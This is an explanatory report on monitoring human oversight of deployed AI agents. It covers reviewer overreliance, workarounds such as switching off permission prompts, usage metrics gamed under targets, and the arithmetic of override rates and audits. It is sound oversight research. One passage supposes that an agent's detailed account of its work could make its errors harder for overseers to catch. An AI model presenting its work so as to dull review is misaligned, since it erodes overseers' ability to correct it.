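# Monitoring how people overtrust, override and work around deployed AI agents

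## How can people's reliance on an AI agent go wrong?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running code, sending messages or changing records. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* describes the usual design, in which a language model selects the next action, tools carry it out, and written instructions set out how the agent should behave. The developer builds the agent, and the deployer is the organisation that puts it to work, often a different company. The deployer usually relies on people, called reviewers, to check what the agent does. A reviewer may be a clerk who checks a queue of the agent's proposed actions, or a programmer supervising an agent that writes code for them.

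Reviewers can let bad work through, reject good work, or bypass review. Engineers and psychologists knew about these problems from aircraft, ships and factories long before language models existed, and much of the vocabulary comes from their work.

A hypothetical retailer receives 10,000 refund claims a month. An agent reads each claim, the order record and any photographs from the customer, then proposes to pay or refuse. An employee accepts the proposal or overrides it, which means rejecting, reversing or replacing it. OpenAI's guide lists refund approval in customer service among the jobs that suit an agent, because fixed rules don't handle exceptions and context well. Guidance from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, lists financial transactions among the agent operations that need stricter approval.

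### Where a person can step in

The refund employee can intervene only at the moment of approval, but coding agents give their users more chances. Before any work starts, the user sets permissions, which determine what the agent may do without asking. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes rules that approve or block particular tools in advance. The user can also ask for a plan, in which case Claude Code reads the files and drafts its changes without making them. The user then approves the draft, edits it or sends it back. xAI's *Plan Mode* describes much the same step.

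While working, the agent can pause before an action and wait for a person to respond. Claude Code's Manual mode does this before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In an example from OpenAI's developer documentation, the agent pauses before cancelling a customer's order until a person approves or rejects the step. A user who has not asked for such pauses can still watch the agent and interrupt it. The user's last chance to correct mistakes is to review the finished work and undo what is wrong, if that is still possible, though a refund already paid is harder to reverse than an edit to a file.

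It matters which of these points a deployer relies on. A standing permission covers actions that nobody has seen yet, and AWS notes that such grants shift human judgement away from the individual operation, though it considers them useful for routine work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users push back on plans far more than on single permission prompts. As that title indicates, auto mode is replacing the single prompt. A second model now checks most actions in place of the user, although Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

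### Four outcomes of a reviewed decision

When a person does review a proposal, the agent is right or wrong and the person accepts or overrides.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent is right** | Good work goes through | Underuse: good work is lost |
| **Agent is wrong** | Overreliance: an error escapes | The reviewer catches the error |

Overreliance is when the employee accepts the agent's proposal to pay a fraudulent claim, and the payment is then an escaped error. If the employee instead refuses a correct proposal to pay for a broken kettle, that is underuse, which is probably easier to overlook because it can look like diligence.

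*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on how people use AI advice, ten of which scored participants in roughly this way. The score is based only on the final decision, so an employee who accepts everything from an agent that is nearly always right will nearly always land in the top left cell without having judged anything. Another ten experiments used a finer method that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. Participants first answer alone, then see the AI's advice, then give a final answer. The experimenter can then check whether people who began with a wrong answer switched to correct advice, and whether people who began with a right answer kept it when the advice was wrong.

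A deployer can seldom copy this. The refund employee sees the agent's proposal first, and asking for an independent answer beforehand would use up most of the labour the agent was meant to save. In practice, deployers have to use the cruder table, and even that is hard to fill in. The retailer's records show which proposals employees accepted and which they overrode, which fills in the columns but not the rows, because an accepted proposal looks the same in the records whether it was right or wrong. Somebody has to determine whether it was right by making an independent decision after the event, which is called adjudication.

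Real decisions also don't fit the four cells perfectly. Suppose the agent offers a customer £30, the correct sum is £50, and the employee changes the offer to £40. The employee is right to override the agent, but the customer still receives the wrong amount.

### Workarounds leave no decision to classify

The table covers only cases where a proposal reached a person who then decided something. People can skip that step with a workaround, which is a way of getting work done that avoids the agent or the checks around it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper on industrial process control, mentions an automated plant where the operators switched the process to manual at night unless management was present. Some Claude Code users avoid the checks instead, by starting their sessions with permission prompts switched off.

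At the retailer, employees might settle claims in the old system and never open the agent's proposals, or one of them might write a script that clicks "accept" on the whole queue. The first habit leaves no reviewed decisions. The script is worse for measuring reliance, because it fills the log with acceptances that look like reviews. An unreviewed action is not always a workaround, however. If the retailer has decided to send small refunds automatically, employees haven't bypassed a review, and any fault lies in the policy.

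### Misuse, disuse and trust

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley defined terms that researchers still apply to these failures. Use is an operator voluntarily switching automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which shows up as poor monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is neglect of automation, commonly caused by false alarms. Designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the real event is. Suppose a detector catches 99 of every 100 faults and gives a false alarm on 1 healthy reading in 100. If one reading in a thousand is a real fault, the operator hears about ten false alarms for each true one, and may reasonably start ignoring the alarm.

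Their fourth term, abuse, is when designers and managers automate functions without regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever the machine doesn't do. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. If reviewers miss many errors, the fault may therefore lie partly in how management designed their queue.

Misuse and disuse depend partly on trust. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as the attitude that a machine or person will help someone achieve their goals under uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust needs to be calibrated, meaning that it matches what the machine can do. Too much trust (overtrust) may lead to misuse, and too little (distrust) may lead to disuse. The review illustrates misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which ran aground after its crew failed to intervene when the automated navigation malfunctioned. It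 illustrates disuse with paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

People can trust an agent the right amount on average and still rely on it too much or too little for particular tasks. The refund employee might judge the agent's overall ability correctly but trust it equally on late deliveries, which it handles well, and suspected fraud, which it handles badly. Lee and See call this low functional specificity. They describe a similar problem over time, when trust reflects only a machine's long-run record and not changes in what it can do.

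### Why asking about trust is not enough

A deployer cannot reliably detect overreliance by asking reviewers how far they trust the agent, because trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour. Lee and See list several reasons why the two may not match. Operators may trust a machine but not use it, because they have no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Raees and Papangelis note that people may also distrust a system but have to rely on it. An employee with four hundred claims to clear by five o'clock may think poorly of the agent and still accept every proposal. A questionnaire about trust would miss this overreliance because the employee does not overtrust the agent.

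How much people say they trust automation may not show how well they monitor it. Lee and See report a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, which compared people's scores on a questionnaire about their general tendency to trust automation with the number of automation failures they detected. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored as highly complacent detected 53.4% of the failures, compared with 18.7% for the rest. This is one condition of one experiment, and the questionnaire covered automation in general, so the result does not establish that trusting people make better monitors. But a deployer who used those scores to identify weak reviewers would have picked the wrong people. Raees and Papangelis reach a compatible view of the newer AI experiments, 20 of which collected ratings such as trust or confidence alongside behaviour. They conclude that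 the ratings do not necessarily show whether people rely on the right advice.

People do tend to rely on automation they trust, as Lee and See also found, so trust ratings from a survey may still help explain a pattern already seen in their decisions.

Complacent behaviour means monitoring an automated system too little. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) found that it occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. Automation bias is a tendency to over-rely on an automated system, and *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses the term to include cases where people favour the system's output despite contradictory information. An employee who answers the telephone while approving refunds, and never opens the photographs, is complacent. One who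 opens the photograph, sees an intact kettle and still accepts the agent's finding that it arrived broken shows automation bias. Both decisions fall in the same cell of the table, though more time per claim might help the first employee and do little for the second.

### The difficulty of supervising a reliable system

These problems may not become less important as agents improve. Bainbridge argued that the more advanced an industrial control system is, the more it may depend on its human operator, even though the system has made the operator less able to step in.

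Bainbridge argued that physical skills deteriorate without use, and so does knowledge, because people can quickly recall only what they recall often. A former expert who has spent years watching an automated process may therefore handle it like a beginner when they have to take over, which is when something unusual has gone wrong. Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, while someone who responds to a sudden alarm starts without that knowledge. She also reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would never acquire those skills. Similarly, new recruits who have only ever seen an agent's proposals on refund claims may not learn to recognise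 a doubtful claim the way employees did when they decided claims themselves.

Operators also have trouble staying alert. Laboratory studies of vigilance had found that even highly motivated people can keep effective visual attention on a source for only about half an hour if very little happens on it. Bainbridge added that operators will not monitor a system well if it has worked acceptably for a long time. Managers had tried to enforce attention by making operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

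Unlike someone watching a dial, a refund employee has to click on every claim, but the logbook suggests that the click guarantees little. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) raises a stronger objection, that effective oversight requires people to be in a position to intervene when it matters, not to approve every action. That seems right, but being in that position takes the skill and awareness that Bainbridge expected to fade.

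Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to agents and think the problem is harder there. A reviewer of a conventional prediction system checks one output, while an agent produces plans, tool calls and intermediate results faster than anyone can meaningfully review them. The user often has to pursue a goal and supervise the agent at the same time, and repeated requests for permission cause approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. This is a position paper, and it describes the evidence that Bainbridge's argument extends to agents as still emerging. The effect on people's skills will depend on how much of the work they continue to do themselves. Bainbridge suggested, among other things, letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift. She also thought that the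 most successful automated systems, those that rarely need a person, might require the greatest investment in training.

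## What do adoption rates show?

Adoption rates are often the first figures a deployer has about an agent, because software companies include them in the product. They show whether and how often people use the agent, but very little about how much work people give it or what happens to that work afterwards.

Microsoft's adoption figures for Copilot, its AI assistant for office software, are typical. The simplest is the number of employees with a licence. Microsoft counts an employee as active if they took at least one intentional action in Copilot during the previous 28 days, and reports active users as a percentage of licensed users. Its dashboard also shows how many actions people took and in how many of the past four weeks they used Copilot. It measures retention by counting returning users, who took at least one action in both the current period and the one before.

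Microsoft's *Copilot Usage Segments* has a stricter category for habitual users, who have used Copilot in at least nine of the past twelve weeks. The company chose nine weeks based on research showing that a habit takes 66 days to form on average, and the other three weeks allow for absences such as leave. A power user meets the same test and averages at least 15 actions a week.

### Why equal rates can hide different behaviour

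Suppose the refund retailer lets employees either open the agent's proposal for a claim or settle the claim in the old system. Its Leeds and Bristol offices have 20 employees each, and each office receives 4,000 claims a month that the agent could handle. Each Leeds employee opens about ten proposals a month, spread over the weeks, while each Bristol employee opens 180. Both offices have an active-user rate of 100%, and after three months everyone in both is a habitual user. But Leeds uses the agent for only 5% of the claims it could handle, compared with 90% in Bristol.

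The power-user test would separate the two offices, since Bristol's employees far exceed 15 actions a week. It would not show whether they read each proposal carefully, accept them all unread, or reject nearly all of them.

ACORD's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Usage Update* shows that a high adoption rate can include many infrequent users. At ACORD, an insurance standards body, 92 of the 93 people with access were active users (98.9%). Of these active users, 54 had used Copilot on ten days or fewer in the past 28, and only two on more than 20 days. Microsoft's *The next measure of AI momentum is work transformed* (2026) describes usage as high when more than 80% of a customer's users are active each month, a threshold ACORD exceeds. The same article counts an agent as active if it completed a single autonomous run in 28 days.

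Adoption rates from different organisations may not be comparable, because Microsoft lets analysts choose whether "active" means one day of use in the whole period, one in every four weeks or one in every week. In April 2026 the software engineer Steve Yegge called AI adoption at Google shallow. Google replied that 40,000 of its people used agents each week, and Yegge proposed counting only those who used four million tokens a day. Tokens are the units of text that a language model reads and writes.

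According to *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026), both sides could be right because a few people account for most use. The study followed 404 engineers at the software company JetBrains for five weeks and found that the heaviest third of users accounted for 79% of all tokens. Where use is this uneven, a company can have many weekly users but few people above a high threshold.

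Token counts are also a poor measure of work done. When an engineer at JetBrains used twice their normal number of tokens in a week, they made only about 10% more commits, which are saved changes to the code. In weeks when engineers used a newly released model, they used about 45% more tokens for the same number of commits, so a model release could raise a company's measured "adoption". Agarwal and colleagues suggest reporting the number of weekly users alongside the share of engineers who use agents on most working days. That would be an improvement, though both figures count users rather than work done.

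### Measuring stages of adoption

*Adoption Telemetry* (Young, 2026) proposes a way to measure how much a group has changed its work, using records that deployed systems already produce. It starts from data by ActivTrak, a workforce-monitoring company, which found that 82% of AI users keep using AI from one quarter to the next but only about 2% use it consistently as part of their workflows.

The event record has one entry for each time someone uses the AI system, with a session identifier, the number of turns in the conversation and whether the task succeeded. Young joins this record to a roster of everyone who has access, because people who never tried the system generate no events and would otherwise be missing from the analysis. The method then places each user in one of five stages.

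| Stage | Proposed test |
|---|---|
| Notice | Has access but has not used the system |
| Attempt | Has used it at least once |
| Navigate | Active in at least 3 separate weeks |
| Transform | Active in at least 6 weeks, with at least 60% of sessions running to 12 turns or more and at least 55% of tasks succeeding |
| Embed | Meets the Transform test and has been active in at least 90% of weeks since first use |

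The number of turns is a weak proxy for complex work, because a long session can mean either that someone has given the agent a demanding task or that they are struggling to get anything useful out of it. Young added the success test partly for this reason.

Young tested the method on six simulated groups of 167 users, one healthy and five with a built-in failure. In the healthy group and one failing group, at least 98% of users reached regular use, so an active-user rate would not have distinguished the two. But 25.1% of the healthy group reached the last two stages, compared with none of the failing group. Another group held long, frequent sessions but succeeded at only 34.5% of its tasks. That group and the group with shallow use both scored 49.9 out of 100 overall, although Young would offer coaching to the first and redesign the workflow for the second.

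These results show that a program can calculate the stages from such records, but not that the stages describe real workforces. Young developed the simulated failures and the thresholds together, and says that the thresholds, such as regular use beginning in the third week, are proposals that have not been validated against real outcomes.

### What became of the work

The stages also leave out what people did with the agent's output, which is a larger problem for anyone monitoring reviewers. Young therefore proposes recording a disposition for each piece of work. The agent may have completed it without review, or a person may have accepted it after review, overridden it, received it as an escalation (a handover that the system's design calls for), or abandoned it midway.

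The healthy disposition depends on how the deployer meant the system to work. An unreviewed payment suggests a workaround if the retailer requires an employee to approve every refund, but not if it has chosen to pay small refunds automatically.

Young describes four patterns that dispositions could reveal and the stages would miss or misread. One is underuse, in which people use the agent constantly and get good output but override it anyway. Bristol's employees might open 3,600 proposals a month, nearly all of them correct, and replace almost every one with their own decision. Only adjudication would reveal this underuse. The stage model could rate Bristol as healthy because employees use the agent often and its tasks succeed, even though they delegate almost nothing to it.

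In another pattern, the agent escalates every task that is at all difficult. If it could pay only up to £5 and had to pass everything else to a manager, employees would use it every day while it settled hardly any claims. Young expects the stage model to lead people to mistake this for shallow use and recommend a new workflow, when the retailer needs to change the agent's permissions.

Usage rates can fall because people have delegated work successfully. Bristol's employees might at first start the agent by hand for each claim. If the retailer then set it to start whenever a claim arrived and to pay small claims itself, invocations per person and the active-user rate would fall sharply, even though the agent handled as many claims as before. A manager looking at the usage chart might order retraining for a team that had delegated its work successfully. Young accepts that the five stages do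 not suit agents that start without a person, but notes that these agents' work still has a disposition.

The last pattern is rubber-stamping, in which the agent completes most work on its own, people review less and less of it, and errors go unnoticed. This pattern would score best of the four under the stage model, because completion is high and there are few escalations and no overrides. Its records would also look much like those of successful delegation. To tell the two apart, the retailer would need to know whether it had decided to stop reviewing those claims, and whether the unreviewed payments were correct. The five dispositions would also miss one common form of rubber-stamping, because an acceptance that nobody read is still recorded as "accepted after review".

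Young has not implemented or tested any of these four patterns, even on simulated data. There are no published figures for how often each disposition occurs in a normal deployment, so a simulation would only have recovered numbers that Young had invented. Overrides are also hard to record, because a system has to connect a person's later action to the agent's earlier output, and many systems do not. If a Bristol employee closes a proposal and pays a different sum through the old system, the retailer may see an abandoned proposal and a payment that looks unrelated.

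### The minimum log

To examine reliance, a deployer needs a log organised by task, with an identifier that links the agent's records to the organisation's own. The log should contain at least the following:

| Record | What it should contain | Why the retailer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible tasks | Every claim the agent could have handled, including those nobody gave it | Shows how much work bypasses the agent |
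| Invocations | When the agent started, and whether a person or an automatic trigger started it | Separates declining use from automation |
| Agent version | The model, instructions, tools and permissions in force | Prevents a change in the agent from looking like a change in staff |
| What the reviewer saw | The proposal, the evidence on screen and anything the reviewer opened | Shows whether the reviewer could have spotted an error |
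| Disposition | Which of the five results occurred, and any change the reviewer made | Shows what became of the agent's work |
| Time spent | Time between opening the proposal and deciding | Helps identify decisions too quick for a real check |
| Reason | Why the reviewer overrode, escalated or abandoned the work | Separates a wrong proposal from a missing permission or a personal preference |
| Later outcome | Complaints, reversals, fraud findings and adjudications | Shows whether the decision was right |

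Some of these are easy to misread. Three seconds may be enough to review a claim for a parcel that the courier has confirmed as lost, and a claim left open over lunch will look as if someone reviewed it for an hour. Reviewers in a hurry may pick the first reason in the menu. Later outcomes take weeks to arrive and will be incomplete, since customers who are overpaid seldom complain. The log also describes employees' behaviour in detail, so privacy rules will limit what a deployer may collect and who may see it.

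At JetBrains, the token records showed when and how much each engineer used an agent, but not what they used it for. Agarwal and colleagues recommend recording each session's task so that a company can compare agent use with the results of the work.

### Why eligible tasks belong in the denominator

The right denominator for an adoption rate depends on what is being measured. Microsoft divides active users by people with licences, which gives the share of licence holders who used the tool. A deployer that wants to know how much work people give to an agent has to divide the tasks they gave it by the tasks they could have given it.

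Measuring acceptances as a share of the proposals employees open, rather than of all eligible cases, can reverse a comparison of how much two offices rely on an agent. Suppose offices in Leeds and Bristol each have 4,000 eligible claims. Leeds employees open 200 proposals and accept 196, while Bristol employees open 3,600 and accept 3,240. Leeds has the higher acceptance rate, at 98% to Bristol's 90%, but it settled only 4.9% of its eligible claims by accepting a proposal, compared with 81% in Bristol. Leeds employees may be opening proposals only for simple claims that they expect the agent to get right, which would also make the agent look more accurate there.

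The retailer must take the list of eligible claims from its claims system, because the agent's log contains only the claims that people gave the agent. Young's roster solves the same problem for people. A claim missing from the log may have gone through the old system, or an employee may have pasted it into an unapproved AI tool.

Managers should define in advance which claims are eligible and record when the definition changes. If the retailer allowed the agent to handle 1,000 more claims a month in Bristol and employees still opened 3,600 proposals, the share of eligible claims with an opened proposal would fall from 90% to 72%, even if no one relied on the agent less. Managers could also raise the share artificially by excluding claims for which employees avoid using the agent.

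For some work, it is hard to list the eligible tasks. Only 35% of the commits at JetBrains referred to an entry in the company's issue tracker, so a list drawn from the tracker would leave out much of the work. Employees in technical roles also reported using coding agents for tasks such as research and planning, which often have no ticket. A deployer could define eligibility for a few kinds of task that it records well, and accept that the adoption rate does not cover the rest.

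Employees may be right to give an agent only a small share of eligible tasks. If the agent handles suspected fraud claims badly, employees who keep those claims for themselves are relying on it appropriately. Young similarly argues for testing an agent before measuring its adoption, since low use of a bad agent mostly reflects people's good judgement.

### When the measure becomes a target

Adoption figures become less informative when managers reward people for raising them. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) quotes in Strathern's better-known 1997 wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart had observed in 1975 that statistical patterns in monetary policy tended to break down once officials used them for control.

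The most detailed evidence on AI use comes from *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a study of a medical-device company in China. In March 2025 the company gave about 5,000 employees an internal AI assistant, and only 14.8% tried it in the first month. The company then required everyone to submit 200 queries a month, with a warning for the first failure and a fine for repeated ones. By the end of June, 59.1% had used the assistant at least once.

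However, much of the extra use was worthless. Among employees who used the assistant in a given month, 12% submitted exactly 200 queries and 95% submitted no more than 220. Activity more than doubled in the last working days of the month. The researchers had the text of every query and found that 31% either repeated one of the employee's earlier queries from that month or was unrelated to work.

In July the company halved the target, but its branches applied the change at different times and some never did. Gong and colleagues could therefore compare employees under the two targets in the same month. The lower target reduced use by about 29 queries per employee per month, or 30%, and about 26 of those 29 were repeated or off-task. The fall in other queries was too small to distinguish from chance. Sales staff's monthly sales rose by 7%, but those data came from only eight branches.

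The study covered an assistant that answered questions, not agents that take actions. The researchers also could not see whether employees used the answers, so they counted a sensible question as genuine use even if nobody read the answer. A deployer could still look for the same signs in its own records, especially totals that cluster just above a target and a rush of use before the deadline.

Evidence from technology companies consists mostly of press reports, which Agarwal and colleagues consider anecdotal. The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon*, drawing on the Financial Times, reported that Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI each week and that some staff ran agents on unnecessary tasks to climb a ranking of token use. Employees admitted to 404 Media that they had cheated, one of them after managers complained that they used AI too little. According to Tech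 Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard*, Amazon says that employees built the ranking as an unofficial project and that the company neither requires teams to use AI nor measures performance by usage. Amazon has closed the ranking and, according to heise online's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*, now measures how regularly developers use AI for meaningful code.

A Meta employee built a similar ranking of the company's 250 heaviest AI users, with titles such as "Token Legend" (Fortune, 2026). Meta closed it because people had shared the data outside the company, according to People Matters' *Meta launches AI leaderboard to track employees, then shuts it down*. Gergely Orosz reported in *The Pulse* that developers at Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce were deliberately wasting tokens to reach usage numbers they treated as targets.

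More careful measures face the same pressure. Young thinks months of successful use are harder to fake than activity, but expects the stage scores to become less reliable if an organisation turns them into targets. If the retailer set a target for the share of eligible claims, Leeds employees could open every proposal and then settle the claim in the old system. A target for accepted proposals would be more dangerous, because the easiest way for reviewers to meet it is to accept proposals without checking them.

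## What does an override rate mean?

The override rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of agent outputs that people reviewed. If the refund retailer's employees review 10,000 proposals in a month and override 300, the rate is 3%. That rate could come from careful employees checking a good agent or inattentive employees checking a bad one.

This is because reviewers reject some of the agent's wrong outputs and also some of its correct ones. Three quantities determine how many overrides there are:

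- e, the agent's error rate, is the share of its outputs that are wrong.
- d, the catch rate, is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers override.
- f, the false override rate, is the share of correct outputs that reviewers override.

Wrong outputs that reviewers override make up e × d of the total. Correct outputs make up 1 − e of the total, and reviewers override a share f of those. The override rate O is therefore:

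O = e·d + (1 − e)·f

The retailer's log gives O but not e, d or f, and one observed number cannot identify three unknowns.

### Two deployments with the same rate

Suppose the retailer could have had one of two deployments. In deployment A, the agent makes few errors and employees catch most of them. In deployment B, the agent makes many errors and employees miss most of them.

| | Deployment A | Deployment B |
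|---|---|---|
| Claims reviewed | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Agent's errors | 300 | 2,000 |
| Errors that employees override | 270 | 200 |
| Correct proposals that employees override | 30 | 100 |
| **Override rate** | **3%** | **3%** |
| Catch rate | 90% | 10% |
| False override rate | 0.31% | 1.25% |
| Override accuracy | 90% | 67% |
| **Escaped errors** | **30** | **1,800** |

Both deployments have a 3% override rate, but 60 times as many errors escape in B.

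The override rate is more useful if the retailer knows the agent's error rate, perhaps from testing before launch. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) works out the limits for decisions with two options, such as paying or refusing a claim. If an AI system is right 70% of the time and people override 30% of its recommendations, between 40% and 100% of the final decisions can be correct. The figure is 100% if every override corrects an error, and 40% if every override replaces a correct recommendation, because people then keep all the system's errors and add as many of their own.

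The same reasoning puts B's final accuracy between 77% and 83%. Its 300 overrides could catch at most 300 of the 2,000 errors, so at least 1,700 escaped. An override rate well below a known error rate therefore proves that errors are getting through. Reviewers can also miss errors when the two rates are equal. A's override rate and error rate are both 3%, and 30 errors still escape.

Override accuracy, the share of overrides in which the agent was wrong, does differ between the two deployments. When there are only two options, a right override corrects an error and a wrong one introduces an error, so review raises accuracy whenever more than half of overrides are right. Review raises accuracy from 97% to 99.4% in A and from 80% to 81% in B. B's employees also do much better than chance, since only 20% of their overrides would be right if they chose which claims to override at random.

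### Auditing what reviewers accepted

The retailer can tell A from B by checking a random sample of the claims that employees accepted. Employees accept 9,700 claims in each deployment, of which 30 are wrong in A and 1,800 in B. In a sample of 300, an auditor should expect to find about one error in A and 56 in B. B's count will vary by chance, but in 95% of samples it will fall between about 43 and 69, far above the count expected in A.

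If the auditor also judges whether each of the 300 overrides was correct, the retailer can estimate all three unknowns. In B, finding 56 errors in a sample of 300 accepted claims implies that employees missed about 1,810 errors overall. Adding the 200 they caught gives about 2,010 errors, so the agent's error rate is about 20% and the catch rate is about 10%.

The estimate is much rougher when escaped errors are rare. There is a 39% chance that the sample from A contains no errors, and a clean sample of 300 is only enough to conclude that fewer than about 1% of accepted claims are wrong, which could still mean nearly 100 escaped errors a month. One error in the sample would suggest a catch rate of 89%, and three would suggest 74%. The retailer could combine several months of audits to get a steadier figure, as long as the agent and the claims haven't changed much over that time.

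Auditing only the overrides measures override accuracy but not escaped errors. Auditors may be tempted to do this because there are fewer overrides to check and someone has already flagged a problem in each. In a hypothetical third deployment, the agent makes 1,500 errors and employees make 300 overrides, 270 of them right. Its override rate and override accuracy are the same as A's, but 1,230 errors escape instead of 30.

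Auditing complaints also fails, because only some errors give anyone a reason to complain. If 1,500 of B's 1,800 escaped errors are overpayments, complaints can reveal at most the other 300. Some complaints will come from customers whom the agent was right to refuse.

An audit can select some claims more often than others, as long as the retailer knows each claim's chance of selection. Suppose an auditor checks all 700 accepted claims above £200 and a random one in 30 of the other 9,000, and finds 40 errors among the large claims and three among the small ones. Each error found among the small claims stands for 30, so the estimate is 40 + (3 × 30) = 130 escaped errors. Ignoring the different chances of selection and applying the overall rate of 43 errors in 1,000 audits to all 9,700 claims would give an estimate of more than 400.

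*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) uses this weighting to decide which outputs an expert should check. Each AI decision comes with a confidence score. The expert checks every decision that scores below a threshold and spot-checks a random share of the rest. If a spot check turns up an error, the threshold rises and the expert checks more. If the expert finds an error below the threshold, the threshold falls slightly. These adjustments are meant to keep the share of errors that escape the expert close to a target the deployer has chosen.

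The method works even if the AI system changes over time or its confidence scores are poor, though poor scores mean more checking. The guarantee is weaker when errors are rare. The expected share of errors that escape differs from the target by at most (1/η + 1/γ)/n, where γ is the spot-check rate, η sets how far the threshold moves after an error, and n is the expected number of errors. If γ and η are both 0.1, the maximum difference is one percentage point for an agent expected to make 2,000 errors and nearly seven for one expected to make 300.

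Gibbs and colleagues assume that the expert is always right, but a deployer can't assume this. Suppose an adjudicator wrongly marks 1% of correct decisions as errors. In A, an audit of 300 accepted claims would then produce about four apparent errors, three of them false, and the retailer would estimate about 130 escaped errors instead of 30. A second adjudicator should therefore recheck every apparent error, which adds little work when there are only a few. Adjudicators should also decide before they see what the agent and the employee chose, or they may defer to the agent as the employee did.

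### When the right answer is late or unknown

Some errors are discovered long after the decision. If a bank takes up to two months to confirm fraud, then at the end of March the retailer will know about a larger share of January's errors than of March's, and employees will appear to have improved. The retailer can avoid this by grouping claims by the month of the decision and counting only the errors found within a fixed period, such as 60 days, after each decision.

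An override can also prevent the retailer from getting evidence about whether it was right. If the agent proposes to pay a claim and the employee refuses to pay, the retailer never sees what would have happened if it had paid. A fraud investigation might have shown that the employee was right, but nobody investigates an unpaid claim. The adjudicator then has to judge the override from the file alone.

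For this reason it helps to record two judgements about each audited claim. One is whether the decision was reasonable given what the employee could see at the time, which is the fair way to assess the employee. The other is whether the decision turned out to be correct, which the retailer needs to know to count its losses. An employee who pays a claim supported by a convincing forged receipt may have made a reasonable decision that was incorrect.

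Other work has no single right answer. A programmer who rewrites an agent's code may have found a fault or just prefer another style. Two adjudicators can score such work separately against a written standard, with a third settling disagreements. Adjudicators should be able to mark a case as undecidable. If 20 of 300 audited outputs are wrong and 30 are undecidable, the deployer should report an error rate between 7% and 17%. Dropping the undecidable cases would give 7.4%, which overstates how precisely the rate is known.

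### Sensitivity and readiness to override

Employees may override more often because they have got better at spotting errors or because they have become more suspicious of every output. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions made on uncertain evidence, separates these two explanations. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people looking for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs.

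The theory assumes that each proposal looks more or less suspicious to the reviewer. Wrong proposals look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap, and the reviewer overrides anything above some threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two groups, measured in standard deviations. The formula is:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false override rate)

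Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. In A, d′ is 1.28 − (−2.74), or about 4.0. In B, it is −1.28 − (−2.24), or about 1.0. A's employees can nearly always tell a wrong proposal from a right one, while B's employees are poor at it.

A reviewer's general readiness to override is called the criterion. It is the position of their threshold, and it is separate from their sensitivity. Suppose B's manager tells employees to be more suspicious, and they lower their thresholds until they catch half of the errors. If their sensitivity stays the same, they will also override about 1,350 correct proposals, up from 100. The override rate rises from 3% to about 23%, even though the employees are no better at judging claims.

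The best threshold depends on how common errors are and what each kind of mistake costs, as *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets out. A reviewer should override when the evidence is more likely to come from a wrong proposal than a right one by at least this factor:

(1 − e)/e × (cost of a false override ÷ cost of an escaped error)

If the two costs are equal, the factor is about 32 in A and 4 in B. A's employees should need much stronger evidence to override the agent, because almost all of its proposals are right.

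If an escaped error and a false override cost the same, B's employees are already close to the best threshold. They and the agent together make 1,900 wrong final decisions, and the best threshold would only reduce that to about 1,880. If an escaped error costs ten times as much as a false override, the best threshold would have them override about 73% of all proposals, and the retailer might as well have them decide claims by hand. A general instruction to override more or less wouldn't make B a good deployment in either case. The retailer needs a better agent, or employees who can see and use better evidence about each claim.

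These calculations assume that suspicion follows two normal curves with the same spread, which we can't check from a single pair of rates. Averages can also hide differences between employees. B's catch rate of 10% could mean that all employees find errors hard to see, or that one in ten catches every error while the rest accept proposals without reading them.

Scoring right and wrong advice separately helps show whether people can tell the two apart. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to AI advice raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The effect of explanations on acceptance did not measurably differ between right and wrong advice, so the gain in appropriate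 decisions is not evidence that people became better at distinguishing them.

An agent's own account of its work could affect either quantity. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which uses language models as overseers, distinguishes two ways a long record of apparently careful steps might influence an overseer. The record might make errors harder to catch, which would lower sensitivity. It might also give the overseer more steps to doubt, which would shift the criterion and lead to more rejections of correct work. A deployer that saw only the override rate could not tell whether a reviewer had lost sensitivity or become less suspicious.

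### Comparing the decision with the person's own judgement

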